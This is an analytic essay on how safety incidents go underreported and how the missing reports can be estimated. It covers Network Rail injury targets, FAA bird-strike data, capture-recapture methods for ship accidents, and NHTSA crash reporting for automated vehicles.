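In October 2007 Network Rail began ranking its 40 local maintenance units in a safety league table. Managers of the bottom ten had to explain themselves to the maintenance director. A lost-time injury took 50 points off a unit's score, but in 2008/09 the unit could earn up to 80 points by investigating it well.

The larger penalty came from the Safety 365 Challenge, which gave certificates, fleeces and mugs to teams that went a year without a reportable injury. Under the 2009/10 scoring, an average unit that lost its one-year certificate because of an injury also lost 4,300 points. But when Network Rail recalculated that year's table without the injury scores, no unit moved more than nine places, and the top and bottom units stayed the same.

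Frontline staff thought injuries affected the table most, although managers' safety tours contributed far more points. They said they would not hide an injury for the sake of the table. Their managers felt the pressure more. After a reportable accident in his team, a section manager had to travel to London for what was apparently a group discussion but felt like a reprimand. Staff noticed that some senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

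One part of the table gave units a good reason to report near misses between trains and workers. A unit gained 100 points if its own staff reported one, but lost 50 if only the train driver did. Staying silent was risky because the driver might report the near miss anyway, whereas injuries had no comparable outside witness.

The ratio in Maintenance rose slightly in the year that the certificates began and fell every year after the league tables started. This timing suggests that the tables did more harm than the certificates. But Network Rail was also reorganising repeatedly, and workers feared that reporting an accident would mark them out for redundancy. They also worried about an attendance policy under which three absences in six months could start a process that ended in dismissal. Managers could disregard absences caused by work accidents, but many workers did not know this.

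### Bonuses

SHP's *rail bosses rewarded despite safety reporting concerns* reported Unite's complaint that seven directors had earned £2.36 million in bonuses despite ORR's concerns. RSSB found that no Network Rail bonus depended directly on the accident rate. But the committee that set directors' bonuses could adjust them for safety, and it cut the 2009/10 awards by a fifth, largely because of workers' deaths.

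Correct reporting would probably not have changed that decision. The company's weighted injury measure counted 200 lost-time injuries as one death, so adding the missing injuries would have raised it by only about 5.5% in 2009/10. RSSB concluded that the indirect link to bonuses had not been a significant cause of underreporting. Network Rail (2011) went further, claiming in its press release that the review had found "no link" with executive bonuses.

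This argument is convincing for directors but less so for the managers below them. The accident rate counted towards regional maintenance directors' performance ratings, the league table counted towards local managers' ratings, and these ratings affected bonuses. The interviews also showed that people often responded to the effect they believed a measure had, so a small real effect on pay does not rule out a larger effect on behaviour. At one contractor, a single reportable accident was said to cut the company bonus by 10% to 15%.

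### Concealment that no director ordered

RSSB concluded that most of the underreporting was deliberate. Workers chose not to report injuries they knew were reportable, managers discouraged them from reporting, and some contractors had an unwritten policy against it. RSSB found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone to hide injuries. The directors had not intended the underreporting, but they had introduced the targets and league tables without considering how they might affect reporting or arranging independent checks of the data.

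The review did not count how many omissions were deliberate and how many were mistakes. Reporting recovered quickly after the new briefing, which could suggest that many managers had misunderstood the rules. But by then ORR and Unite were watching, and Network Rail was removing injury penalties from the league table, so people who had concealed injuries also had reason to stop.

### Goodhart's law

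Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. An accident-rate target rewards people for lowering the reported rate, whether or not they prevent accidents.

A manager could lower Network Rail's rate by preventing injuries, by reporting fewer of them or by increasing the hours used to calculate it. RSSB found examples of all three, including people who had moved working hours between projects on paper to improve one project's rate. Network Rail's rules (2009) included office hours and paid travelling time in the calculation, so more office work could also lower a project's rate.

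The missing reports then made the next target harder to meet. The rate appeared to be 0.159 accidents per 100,000 hours at the end of 2009/10, and Network Rail set a target of 0.150 for the following year, a cut of 6%. The corrected rate was 0.18, so a manager who reported everything would have needed a cut of 17% to meet the target.

The original figures also exaggerated the improvement in safety. They showed lost-time injuries falling from 301 in 2005/06 to 102 in 2009/10. According to the corrected figures, major injuries, which are harder to hide, fell only from 101 to 96.

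Counting good safety work instead of injuries can also produce unreliable figures. The league table gave a point for each hazard removed, and managers cited a unit that had counted each discarded hypodermic needle as a separate hazard.

RSSB put only part of the blame on targets and argued that they could work in a company that treated a missed target as a chance to learn. Still, it recommended that Network Rail stop using its two injury rates as targets and remove them from bonuses and personal objectives, but continue to monitor them.

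### Later checks

Network Rail largely followed this advice. The engineering firm Arup, which checked the company's data for ORR, found in *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk* (2012) that Network Rail had abolished the links to bonuses and dropped all accident rate targets except a national one that the government required.

Between 2009/10 and the first 28 weeks of 2011/12, the ratio of lost-time to major injuries rose from 0.95 to 4.5 in Maintenance and from 0.45 to 1.6 in Infrastructure Projects. (Arup's starting figures are lower than those in the table above, perhaps because they leave out the corrections.) Arup expected a ratio of about two to one for projects, as in construction. By that standard, RSSB had overestimated the number of missing reports from contractors, but the ratio of 4.5 in Maintenance suggests that it had underestimated the number missing there.

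Arup also visited two small companies that supplied labour to contractors. Neither had heard of Network Rail's campaign to encourage near-miss reporting. Arup saw no direct evidence of underreporting at either company, but thought self-employed workers with insecure jobs would ignore most minor accidents.

A year later, Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013) compared six larger contractors' records with ORR's. Four matched. The other two contractors had reported more accidents than ORR had on file, and Arup could not fully explain why. ORR issued no receipts, so a contractor could not easily tell whether a report had arrived. The comparison could reveal reports lost on the way to ORR, but not injuries that a contractor had never recorded.

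In both years, Arup gave the accident rate the grade that ORR wanted. It gave a much lower grade to the data on hand-arm vibration syndrome, a disease caused by vibrating tools, partly because Network Rail was poor at reporting legally reportable cases.

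## Bird strikes and ship accidents: estimating the reports that are missing

RSSB estimated Network Rail's missing injuries from a ratio that nobody knew exactly. Researchers who study bird strikes and ship accidents have had more data, because airlines, engine makers, insurers and commercial database providers keep their own records of many of the same events. The researchers can estimate the probability that an event is reported by checking how many of the events in those records also appear in the official count.

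### How many bird strikes reach the FAA

The FAA has collected reports of *wildlife strikes*, in which an aircraft hits an animal, since 1965. The reports are voluntary, and about 97% involve birds. In January 2009 a US Airways airliner came down on the Hudson River after Canada geese entered both engines. The FAA then had the wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer examine whether to make reporting compulsory.

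*Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009) begins with two older estimates of the share of strikes that reached the national database. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared the database with independent records from one airport in New York and one in Hawaii and found that it contained fewer than 20% of the known strikes. A later comparison with 14 sets of records from three airlines and three airports, mostly from the 1990s, gave about 20%. Neither the database nor the independent records included strikes that nobody noticed, so the true share was probably lower.

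For 2004 to 2008, Dolbeer used a different method. He chose 27 airports where a biologist had overseen a wildlife programme for at least five years, and assumed that they reported every strike. They reported 29.2 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings. The other 214 passenger airports in the same states reported 6.5, and the 281 in the remaining states reported 7.1. The traffic-weighted national average was 11.3. If the true rate was 29.2 everywhere, the database contained 39% of all strikes (11.3 ÷ 29.2).

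The true rate was probably not the same everywhere, because an airport with many birds has more reason to hire a biologist. Damaging strikes, which people are more likely to report, were 3.6 times as frequent at the 27 airports as at the other 214. If that difference was entirely real and harmless strikes differed by the same factor, the 214 airports reported about 80% of their strikes, compared with 22% under Dolbeer's assumption of equal rates. But the 27 airports surely missed some strikes as well, which would make 39% too high.

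Dolbeer later estimated the reporting rate at 47% for 2009 to 2013, according to ISHN's *Planes v. wildlife* (2015). That article gives the rate for the earlier period as 42% instead of 39%.

The 20% and 39% estimates come from different methods, but an engine manufacturer's own list of cases in which birds entered its engines supports the increase. The FAA's database included 128 (43%) of the manufacturer's 299 cases from 1990 to 1994 and 247 (83%) of its 297 cases from 2004 to 2008. The share nearly doubled in both comparisons. The percentages for engine cases are higher than Dolbeer's, probably because a bird in an engine is more serious than most strikes.

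### All strikes and damaging strikes

We can correct the trend if we estimate the reporting probability for each period. Reports per 100,000 take-offs and landings at passenger airports were 3.2 times as high in 2004–2008 as in 1990–1994. If the reporting probability rose 1.9-fold, the actual strike rate rose about 1.7-fold, and better reporting explains more of the increase than extra strikes do. A real increase is plausible too, since the number of geese that live in North America all year had been growing by about 7% a year, and birds may find it harder to avoid aircraft with quieter modern engines.

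Yearly reports of wildlife strikes rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013, according to AIN's *Wildlife strike reports continue increase* (2015). They reached 17,228 in 2019, according to the *Annual Wildlife Strike Report* from Wildlife Services, the government agency that compiles the database. But reports of strikes that damaged the aircraft rose from 340 in 1990 to 764 in 2000, then fell to 605 in 2013.

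The number of damaging strikes in the database fell by a third between 2000 and 2008, to 512, even though reporting was improving, which should have raised it. This makes the fall more convincing than most falling counts in aviation. Dolbeer credits airport programmes that target the most dangerous species. For instance, reported strikes involving Canada geese declined after 2000, although there were more geese. The later rise, to 605 in 2013, is harder to interpret because better reporting could account for much of it.

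The severity check also works for bird strikes. At smaller airports without scheduled passenger service, about half of the reported strikes had damaged the aircraft, compared with 11% at passenger airports. Between 2004 and 2008, 85% of these smaller airports had no strikes in the database. People there seem to have reported strikes mostly when they caused damage. Reported rates also varied among the 13 largest airlines, from about 6 to about 60 strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings.

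Dolbeer concluded that a reporting rate of 39% was enough to track national trends and advised against making reporting compulsory. His conclusion is reasonable for damaging strikes and for learning which species are dangerous, but less convincing for the total number of strikes, because his results suggest that the reporting rate had roughly doubled. Some of the missing reports could also have been obtained. Dolbeer (2009), in *Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 2*, found that the FAA's regional offices had information on strikes that never entered the national database, and that many airlines kept records but did not necessarily pass them on.

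### Estimating a total from two lists

The comparison with the engine maker's list gives the probability that one kind of strike is reported to the FAA. Capture-recapture uses the same reasoning to estimate the total number of events, including those on neither list. The name comes from biologists, who catch, mark and release some fish, then count how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose *N* events happened, and nobody knows *N*. List A contains *a* of them, list B contains *b*, and *c* appear on both. List A therefore caught a share *a* ÷ *N* of all events, which we cannot calculate directly. But we can see that it caught *c* ÷ *b* of the events on list B. If the events on list B are typical in this respect, the two shares should be about equal:

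**a ÷ N = c ÷ b, so N = (a × b) ÷ c**

Suppose list A has 60 events, list B has 50, and 20 are on both. List A contains 20 of list B's 50 events, or 40%. Its 60 events should therefore be about 40% of all events, which puts the total at about 150. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different events, so about 60 are on neither.

This estimate has a wide margin of random error. The Chapman estimator, a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers, gives 147, with a 95% confidence interval of about 109 to 186.

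The formula depends on four conditions. First, the population must be closed, meaning that both lists cover the same period, area and kinds of event. Second, the analyst must match the records correctly. Overlooking five of the 20 shared events would raise the estimate from 150 to 200, and wrongly matching five other pairs would lower it to 120. Third, the lists must be independent, meaning that an event's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. Fourth, on at least one of the lists, every event must have had the same chance of being recorded, as it would in a random sample.

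### Ship accidents in two databases

Ship accidents suit this method because national authorities and commercial firms both record them. Psarros, Skjong and Eide (2010) studied tanker accidents from February 1997 to February 2007, using 2,209 records from the Norwegian Maritime Directorate and 2,540 from Lloyd's Register Fairplay, a commercial database of ships worldwide. To make the two sources comparable, they looked only at ships registered in Norway. They found that the Directorate had recorded at most 41% of the accidents and Fairplay at most 30%, according to *Reporting of Accidents and Incidents* (2014), which INTERTANKO and six other shipping bodies submitted to the International Maritime Organization. If the two databases were independent, combining them would still have missed about 41% of accidents (0.59 × 0.70).

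The three researchers also compared Fairplay with the accidents listed on the websites of six *flag states*, the countries where ships are registered. The flag states' estimated reporting rates ranged from 24% to 82%.

Hassel, Asbjørnslett and Hole (2011), in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, made a similar comparison for 2005 to 2009 and concluded that roughly half of all accidents went unreported. The thesis behind the article, Hassel (2010), has the same title and explains how he made the comparison for eight countries. He kept only six types of accident, such as collisions, fires and strandings, and only those to commercial ships of more than 100 gross tonnes that were away from their berths. Norway sent him 11,873 entries, 9,558 of them about workplace accidents, and 596 remained after he applied his criteria. He then matched the entries to Fairplay's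 by hand, accepting a difference of up to 14 days between the dates if everything else agreed.

The table shows his results for five of the countries. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Flag state | In Fairplay | In the authority's records | In both | Estimated total | Authority's share | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 608 | 722 | 454 | 967 | 75% | 9% |
| United Kingdom | 401 | 1,428 | 229 | 2,501 | 57% | 36% |
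| Norway | 529 | 596 | 203 | 1,553 | 38% | 41% |
| Denmark | 189 | 220 | 45 | 924 | 24% | 61% |
| United States | 632 | 2,362 | 135 | 11,058 | 21% | 74% |

Hassel trusted the data from Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway most. The American file contained only collisions and groundings, and officials could not tell him why. A fire on an American ship could be in Fairplay but not in that file, so the authority's share of 21% partly reflects which types of accident the file covered.

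The published article gives a range of 14% to 74% for the flag states. Those figures match the results for the United States and Canada from a different formula, Chao's lower bound, which estimates the unseen accidents by squaring the number that appear on only one list and dividing by four times the number on both. Hassel preferred this formula because he considered it less sensitive to links between the lists.

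Chao's formula can greatly overestimate the total when one list is much more complete than the other. Suppose 1,000 accidents happen, and two independent lists include 80% and 10% of them. The simple formula gives the correct total, 800 × 100 ÷ 80 = 1,000, but Chao's gives about 2,530. In the British case, the authority recorded more than three times as many accidents as Fairplay. Chao's formula raises the estimated total from 2,501 to 3,652, and the imbalance between the lists could account for the whole increase.

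Hassel also checked the estimates against insurance claims, multiplying the number of claims per ship in a database of Nordic marine insurers by the size of each national fleet. For Norway this gave 2,579 accidents, far more than the 1,553 in the table, even though the insurers tried to avoid ships with poor records and received claims only for damage above the deductible. The two-list estimate may be too low, or some claims may have concerned damage outside Hassel's six accident types. For the United Kingdom the method gave 1,340, which must be too low because the two databases already contained 1,600 different accidents. The insured ships were evidently not typical of the British fleet.

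Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala (2016), in *Marine traffic, accidents, and underreporting in the Baltic Sea*, compared two accident databases and similarly estimated that 40% to 50% of accidents went unreported. But a single estimate does not help to interpret a trend. Reported collisions and groundings in the Gulf of Finland fell from 25 in 2005 to 10 in 2006. To find out whether reporting had fallen, an analyst would need a separate estimate for each year, and with so few accidents, too few would appear in both databases to give a useful one.

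### When both lists miss the same events

The researchers called their reporting rates upper limits because ship databases are probably not independent. According to *Mapping accident reporting procedures in the maritime transportation sector*, the crew normally tell the ship's owner about an accident, and the owner reports it to the flag state. If the crew keep quiet about a minor grounding, it may never reach any database. A large fire attracts news coverage, from which both the authority and the commercial firm can learn of it. Hassel also notes that officials have some contact with Fairplay.

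Suppose, for example, that 200 accidents happen, 100 dramatic and 100 minor. List A includes 50% of the dramatic accidents and 10% of the minor ones, for a total of 60. List B includes 40% and 10%, for a total of 50. Within each group the lists are independent, so they share 20 dramatic accidents and one minor one. The formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 21, or about 143, well below the true total of 200. These lists are almost identical to those in the first example, where the formula gave 150, and nothing in them would reveal the mistake.

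The error grows as minor events become more numerous and less likely to be listed. If there are 100 dramatic accidents and 500 minor ones, list A might include 55% of the dramatic accidents and list B 45%, while each includes only 1% of the minor ones. The lists again contain 60 and 50 accidents, and they share about 25. The estimate is about 120, which is close to the number of dramatic accidents but only a fifth of the true total of 600.

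An analyst can reduce this bias by estimating each group separately. In the example with 200 accidents, the estimate is 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100 for the dramatic ones and 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100 for the minor ones, and both are correct. But the second estimate depends on a single shared accident. With two shared accidents it would be 50, and with none the formula would give no answer.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high, when people who report to one system avoid the other. Fewer than 10% of the near midair collisions reported to the FAA also appeared in NASA's database. If that share applied in 1987, when NASA received 371 reports, the formula would give a total above 3,700, more than three times the number of reports the FAA received. But pilots may have chosen to report to NASA because doing so gave them limited immunity, so the small overlap doesn't necessarily mean that many near misses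 went unreported. NASA also removes identifying details, which makes it harder to match reports.

### What each method needs

Capture-recapture needs a second list detailed enough to match individual events, and its compilers should learn of events in a different way from the compilers of the first list. The engine maker's list nearly meets these conditions, because the manufacturer could hear about a damaged engine whether or not anyone had told the FAA. But it covers only strikes that affect engines, so it is little help in estimating how many strikes on other parts of the aircraft, such as the wings, go unreported.

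An audit can estimate the reporting probability without an existing second list. Auditors pick some flights or working hours at random, search the original recordings for events, and check how many of those events the organisation had reported. If they find 40 events and the organisation had reported 12 of them, the estimated reporting probability is 30%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Mathematically, this is capture-recapture with a second list that the auditors deliberately make independent of the organisation's reports. An audit requires recordings that show the events, such as the radar data that exposed controllers' errors at Dallas–Fort Worth. Dolbeer's 27 airports were a weak substitute for an audit, because he did not choose them at random and they reported their own strikes.

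Estimating missing reports from events too serious to hide, as RSSB did with railway injuries, requires the least data, but the normal ratio of minor events to severe ones may change. In 1990 the FAA received about 5.4 strike reports for every report of damage. At that ratio, the 512 damaging strikes of 2008 would correspond to about 2,800 reports, but the FAA received 7,516. An analyst using the 1990 ratio would have found no sign of missing reports in 2008.

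If none of these is available, researchers can ask the people involved. Haslbeck, Schmidt-Moll and Schubert (2015), in *Pilots’ Willingness to Report Aviation Incidents*, used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 86 pilots from one airline how many of each of 35 kinds of event they had experienced in the past year and how many they had reported. The pilots said they had reported about 55% of bird strikes and 26% of losses of separation, but only about one in 1,000 departures from standard procedures.

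These figures depend on memory, as NASA's pilot survey did, and on what a pilot counts as an event. Some pilots recalled as many as 1,000 departures from procedure, and others none. When the researchers asked how their reporting had changed over ten years, 47% of the pilots said they now wrote fewer reports and 3% said they wrote more, a trend that the airline's report count alone could not have explained.

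#### When one organisation controls every record

Capture-recapture is most misleading when a single organisation keeps both lists. Suppose a company has an automatic log of 60 events and a staff register of 50, which staff fill in by reading the log. All 50 events in the register are also in the log, so the formula gives a total of 60 × 50 ÷ 50 = 60. The log would therefore appear complete even if 1,000 events had happened and the software had missed 940 of them.

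An audit can still work in such a company, but only if outsiders choose the sample and can examine recordings that the company has not filtered or deleted. If the company selects the recordings, the result applies only to the activity it was willing to show. An anonymous survey can reveal only events that staff noticed but did not report, and only if they trust the people asking.

Severe events remain useful if someone outside the organisation would learn of them anyway. The seven shipping bodies assume that collisions reach the databases more often than other accidents because either of the two ships can report them, but they add that nobody has studied this properly. A fire that a ship's own crew puts out has no outside witness. Even if every collision were recorded, estimating the number of fires would still require assuming how many fires normally happen per collision.

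## Crash reports from companies that run automated vehicles

When a self-driving car crashes, its cameras and sensors record what happened, and usually only the company that operates the car has the full recording. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required these companies to report crashes, and it publishes most of what they send.

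### Who must report, and how fast

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced it in August without changing the duties in substance. The agency made larger changes in 2023 and 2025.

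The order covers two kinds of technology. An *automated driving system*, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving under at least some conditions. A *Level 2* driver assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Companies must report a crash only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A system that hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact still counts as engaged.

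NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, gives companies five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For vehicles with an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle was towed away. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems by the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

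Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written account of the crash. They must mark the words in the written account that they consider confidential. NHTSA withholds properly claimed information until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, submitted in 2026, argued that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. Redaction makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has described and classified a crash correctly, though it does not change the number of reports.

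### What NHTSA warns about its own data

The five-day reporting period begins when the company receives *notice* of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, as information from any source and in any form, whether or not the company has verified it. Crashes that the company never hears about still go unreported.

Companies differ greatly in how much they learn about crashes involving their vehicles. Automated driving systems tend to record and transmit detailed data. Many Level 2 cars do not, and most are privately owned, so the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a manufacturer may report more crashes than another simply because it receives better data from its cars. In the first release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported Level 2 crashes. Tesla had many cars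 on the road and they transmit crash data, so this figure does not show whether its system was more dangerous than others.

A company can be slow to learn of even fatal crashes involving its vehicles. Ford learned of a fatal crash involving BlueCruise in San Antonio two weeks after it happened, from a social media post. It learned of another, in Philadelphia, a month after it happened, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the Board found, as quoted by Consumer Reports, that Ford had never designed that programme to transmit crash data or to meet the reporting order. The NTSB (2026) listed manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes among the safety issues it identified. Ford has probably never heard of many less serious crashes, given how long it took to learn of these two.

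The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer technically able to receive the data to find and report crashes. Either change would probably raise the number of reported crashes even if safety stayed the same. NHTSA kept its definition of notice in May 2026, pointing out that it already covers more than data sent by the car.

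NHTSA also warns that the reports lack exposure data. Companies do not have to tell the agency how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel, so it publishes crash counts rather than rates. One crash can produce several reports, because companies file updates and two companies may report the same event. Some companies have labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, which puts crashes in the wrong table.

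### The crashes that stopped being reportable in 2025

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) covered every crash of an engaged automated driving system on a public road if it caused or allegedly caused any damage or injury. The 2025 version narrowed this coverage. The table shows the main changes for crashes in which nobody died or went to hospital and no air bag went off.

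| Type of crash | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, a vehicle had to be towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Level 2, a cyclist contributed to the crash but no vehicle struck the cyclist | Report within 1 day | No report |
| Automated driving, another vehicle hit the car, damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly report | No report |
| Automated driving, the car hit another vehicle or an object, damage of $1,000 or less | Monthly report | Monthly report |
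| Automated driving, damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | Monthly report |

(The last three rows assume that no vehicle was towed and no vulnerable road user was involved.) The new wording also leaves out crashes that cause a minor injury but no property damage, unless they meet one of the criteria for a five-day report.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice on renewing the order, explains that the agency wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle ran into a stationary one. After reading thousands of reports, it had concluded that minor "fender benders" were less likely to help it decide what to investigate. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but the exemption is wider than the reason for it, because it also covers a moving robotaxi that brakes sharply for no good reason and is lightly hit from behind. NHTSA accepts that automated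 cars can contribute to a crash even while stationary, and relies on the more severe cases, complaints and news reports to find such problems.

The company also estimates the damage itself. It must report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit its car if it can reasonably expect the damage to exceed $1,000, so it has some discretion when a scratched bumper might cost $900 or $1,100 to repair. Even honest companies will report different shares of the same kinds of crashes if they estimate repair costs differently.

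Other changes reduced the number of reports without removing any crash from the data. Under the 2023 version, each company involved had to report a crash even if another had already done so. Now one report is generally enough, unless the companies have different information. Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report confirming that they have nothing to report.

In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised NHTSA for dropping some reports and doing little about under-reporting. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. It rejected a suggestion that companies should report near misses, because this would add to the companies' workload. The order is due to run until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

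### Comparing counts before and after the change

We would expect reports to fall after June 2025, when the definition of a reportable crash narrowed, even if driving had become no safer. To compare the two periods, an analyst has to remove from the older data the crashes that companies would no longer have to report.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the guide to the data files, describes an identifier that links reports of the same incident, so analysts can count each crash once. Analysts comparing two periods should also keep only the companies covered in both. Cruise and Apple, for example, were on the list of companies in 2023 but not in 2025.

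The $1,000 threshold makes it difficult to compare the two periods. The older form recorded whether a crash had damaged property but not the repair cost. For older minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one, an analyst therefore cannot tell which would still be reportable. The safest solution is to leave that type of crash out of both periods and compare the rest.

Suppose a robotaxi company drives the same distance in the year before the change and the year after it, and its reports, with duplicates removed, look like this:

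| Type of crash | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Serious enough for a five-day report under the 2025 criteria | 20 | 24 |
| Minor, the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle | 60 | 66 |
| Minor, another vehicle hit the robotaxi | 120 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 120 |

The total falls by 40%, but the first two types, which companies had to report under both versions, rise from 80 to 90. That increase could easily be chance with numbers this small, so the data show no clear change in safety. If the analyst kept the third type, the result would depend on how many of the 120 older crashes had caused more than $1,000 of damage. Comparable crashes could have fallen from 200 to 120, if all of them had, or risen from 80 to 120, if none had.

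The change also affects the severity check, in which a rise in the serious share normally suggests that people have stopped reporting minor events. In this example, the share doubles from 10% to 20%, but only because people no longer have to report those events.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her and stopped. While she was trapped underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

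Cruise told NHTSA about the crash but left the dragging out of its written reports over the following days. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for self-driving cars, said the video Cruise showed its officials on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

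Cruise maintained that it had shown the officials everything. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it all. Staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud because they expected officials to see it in the video. This might explain what happened in the meetings but not the omissions in the written reports.

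In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 in return for deferred prosecution. It had also agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission. Losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more than these three payments combined.

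Cruise's omission would not have changed any total, because the company reported the crash and it counted as serious once the woman went to hospital. But anyone who read the first reports would have put nearly all the blame on the other driver and would not have known that the robotaxi started moving again with the woman underneath it. Mandatory reporting ensured that NHTSA knew about the crash within a day, but Cruise's own video exposed the omission. Regulators obtained the video because they already knew about the crash and because two agencies compared what Cruise had told them.

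### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla had filed many of the reports in a single batch and the others gradually. It told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. NHTSA wanted to establish the cause and extent of the delays, and whether Tesla still had crashes to report. Opening the inquiry was not a finding that Tesla had broken the reporting order.

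Whether Tesla broke the order may depend on when it received notice of the crashes. If its cars had sent crash data that sat unexamined on its servers, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had the information and that the deadline had started. NHTSA's definition of notice covers information "received from any internal or external source", which seems to support that argument. If the data never arrived, Tesla could argue that the deadline had not started.

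If an analyst sorts crashes by the month they happened, late reports make recent months look safer than they were. If the analyst sorts them by the month they were reported, a batch of late reports looks like a sudden rise in crashes. NHTSA's files give both months, so an analyst can measure each company's usual delay and leave out the most recent months, but this does not correct for crashes that a company never reports.

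### Disengagements in California

California used a measure that left much more to the companies' judgement. From the mid-2010s, companies testing self-driving cars there had to file a yearly report on *disengagements*, the occasions when a car stopped driving itself. A disengagement counted if the technology had failed or if the test driver had to take over immediately to keep the vehicle operating safely.

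Drivers took over for many reasons besides safety, such as to end a test or avoid holding up traffic, and the company had to decide afterwards which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Journalists still used the figures to rank companies. In 2018, Waymo reported one disengagement for about every 11,000 miles and Apple reported one for every 1.1 miles.

Apple's reported disengagement rate depended heavily on the definition it used. For most of that reporting year, Apple counted nearly every takeover and reported about three per mile. From July, it counted only "important" disengagements and reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one per 2,000 miles. Improvements to the cars cannot explain such a sudden drop, by a factor of about 6,000, and the two rates are not comparable because they cover different events.

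The measure could also reward unsafe testing. A company could lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by driving on easier roads. In 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on more precisely defined system failures. Crashes are better to count because they involve a physical impact and often another person who can report them.

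### Human drivers report fewer of their crashes

Most of the biases described so far make the reporting party look safer than it is. Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers can instead make the robotaxi company look less safe than it is. A robotaxi's sensors detect even light knocks, and under the 2023 rules the company had to report nearly all of them. Human drivers who scrape bumpers often exchange details and leave, and no official count includes their crash.

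NHTSA economists estimated, largely from a telephone survey, that the police never hear of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Every 100 injury crashes in police records would then represent about 147 actual crashes (100 ÷ 0.68), and every 100 property-damage crashes would represent 250 (100 ÷ 0.40). A robotaxi company that drove as safely as people and reported every crash would therefore appear to have two and a half times as many property-damage crashes as human drivers if its reports were compared with police records.

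Even the corrected figures may be too low for very minor crashes. In a study for Cruise, researchers including a team at the University of Michigan used data recorded in cars driven by human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. They found about 65 crashes per million miles, including very minor ones, which is many times the usual rate in police records. Cruise had a commercial interest in a high human crash rate as a benchmark, but the study's method did not depend on drivers' willingness to report.

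#### How Waymo corrects for this

Waymo's researchers deal with the problem by concentrating on crashes that cause injuries or set off air bags, and by correcting the human benchmark for gaps in police records. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared cars driving without a human at the wheel with human drivers in the same areas, and raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% missing from police records.

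They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Without the correction for crashes that the police miss, these reductions would be smaller but still large. The reduction for cyclists would be about 74%, because Waymo's rate would be 26% of the human rate instead of 18% (0.18 × 1.47), and the reduction for pedestrians would be about 88%. They also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, which the police are much less likely to miss, but the uncertainty was wide (39% to 99%) because there were so few such crashes.

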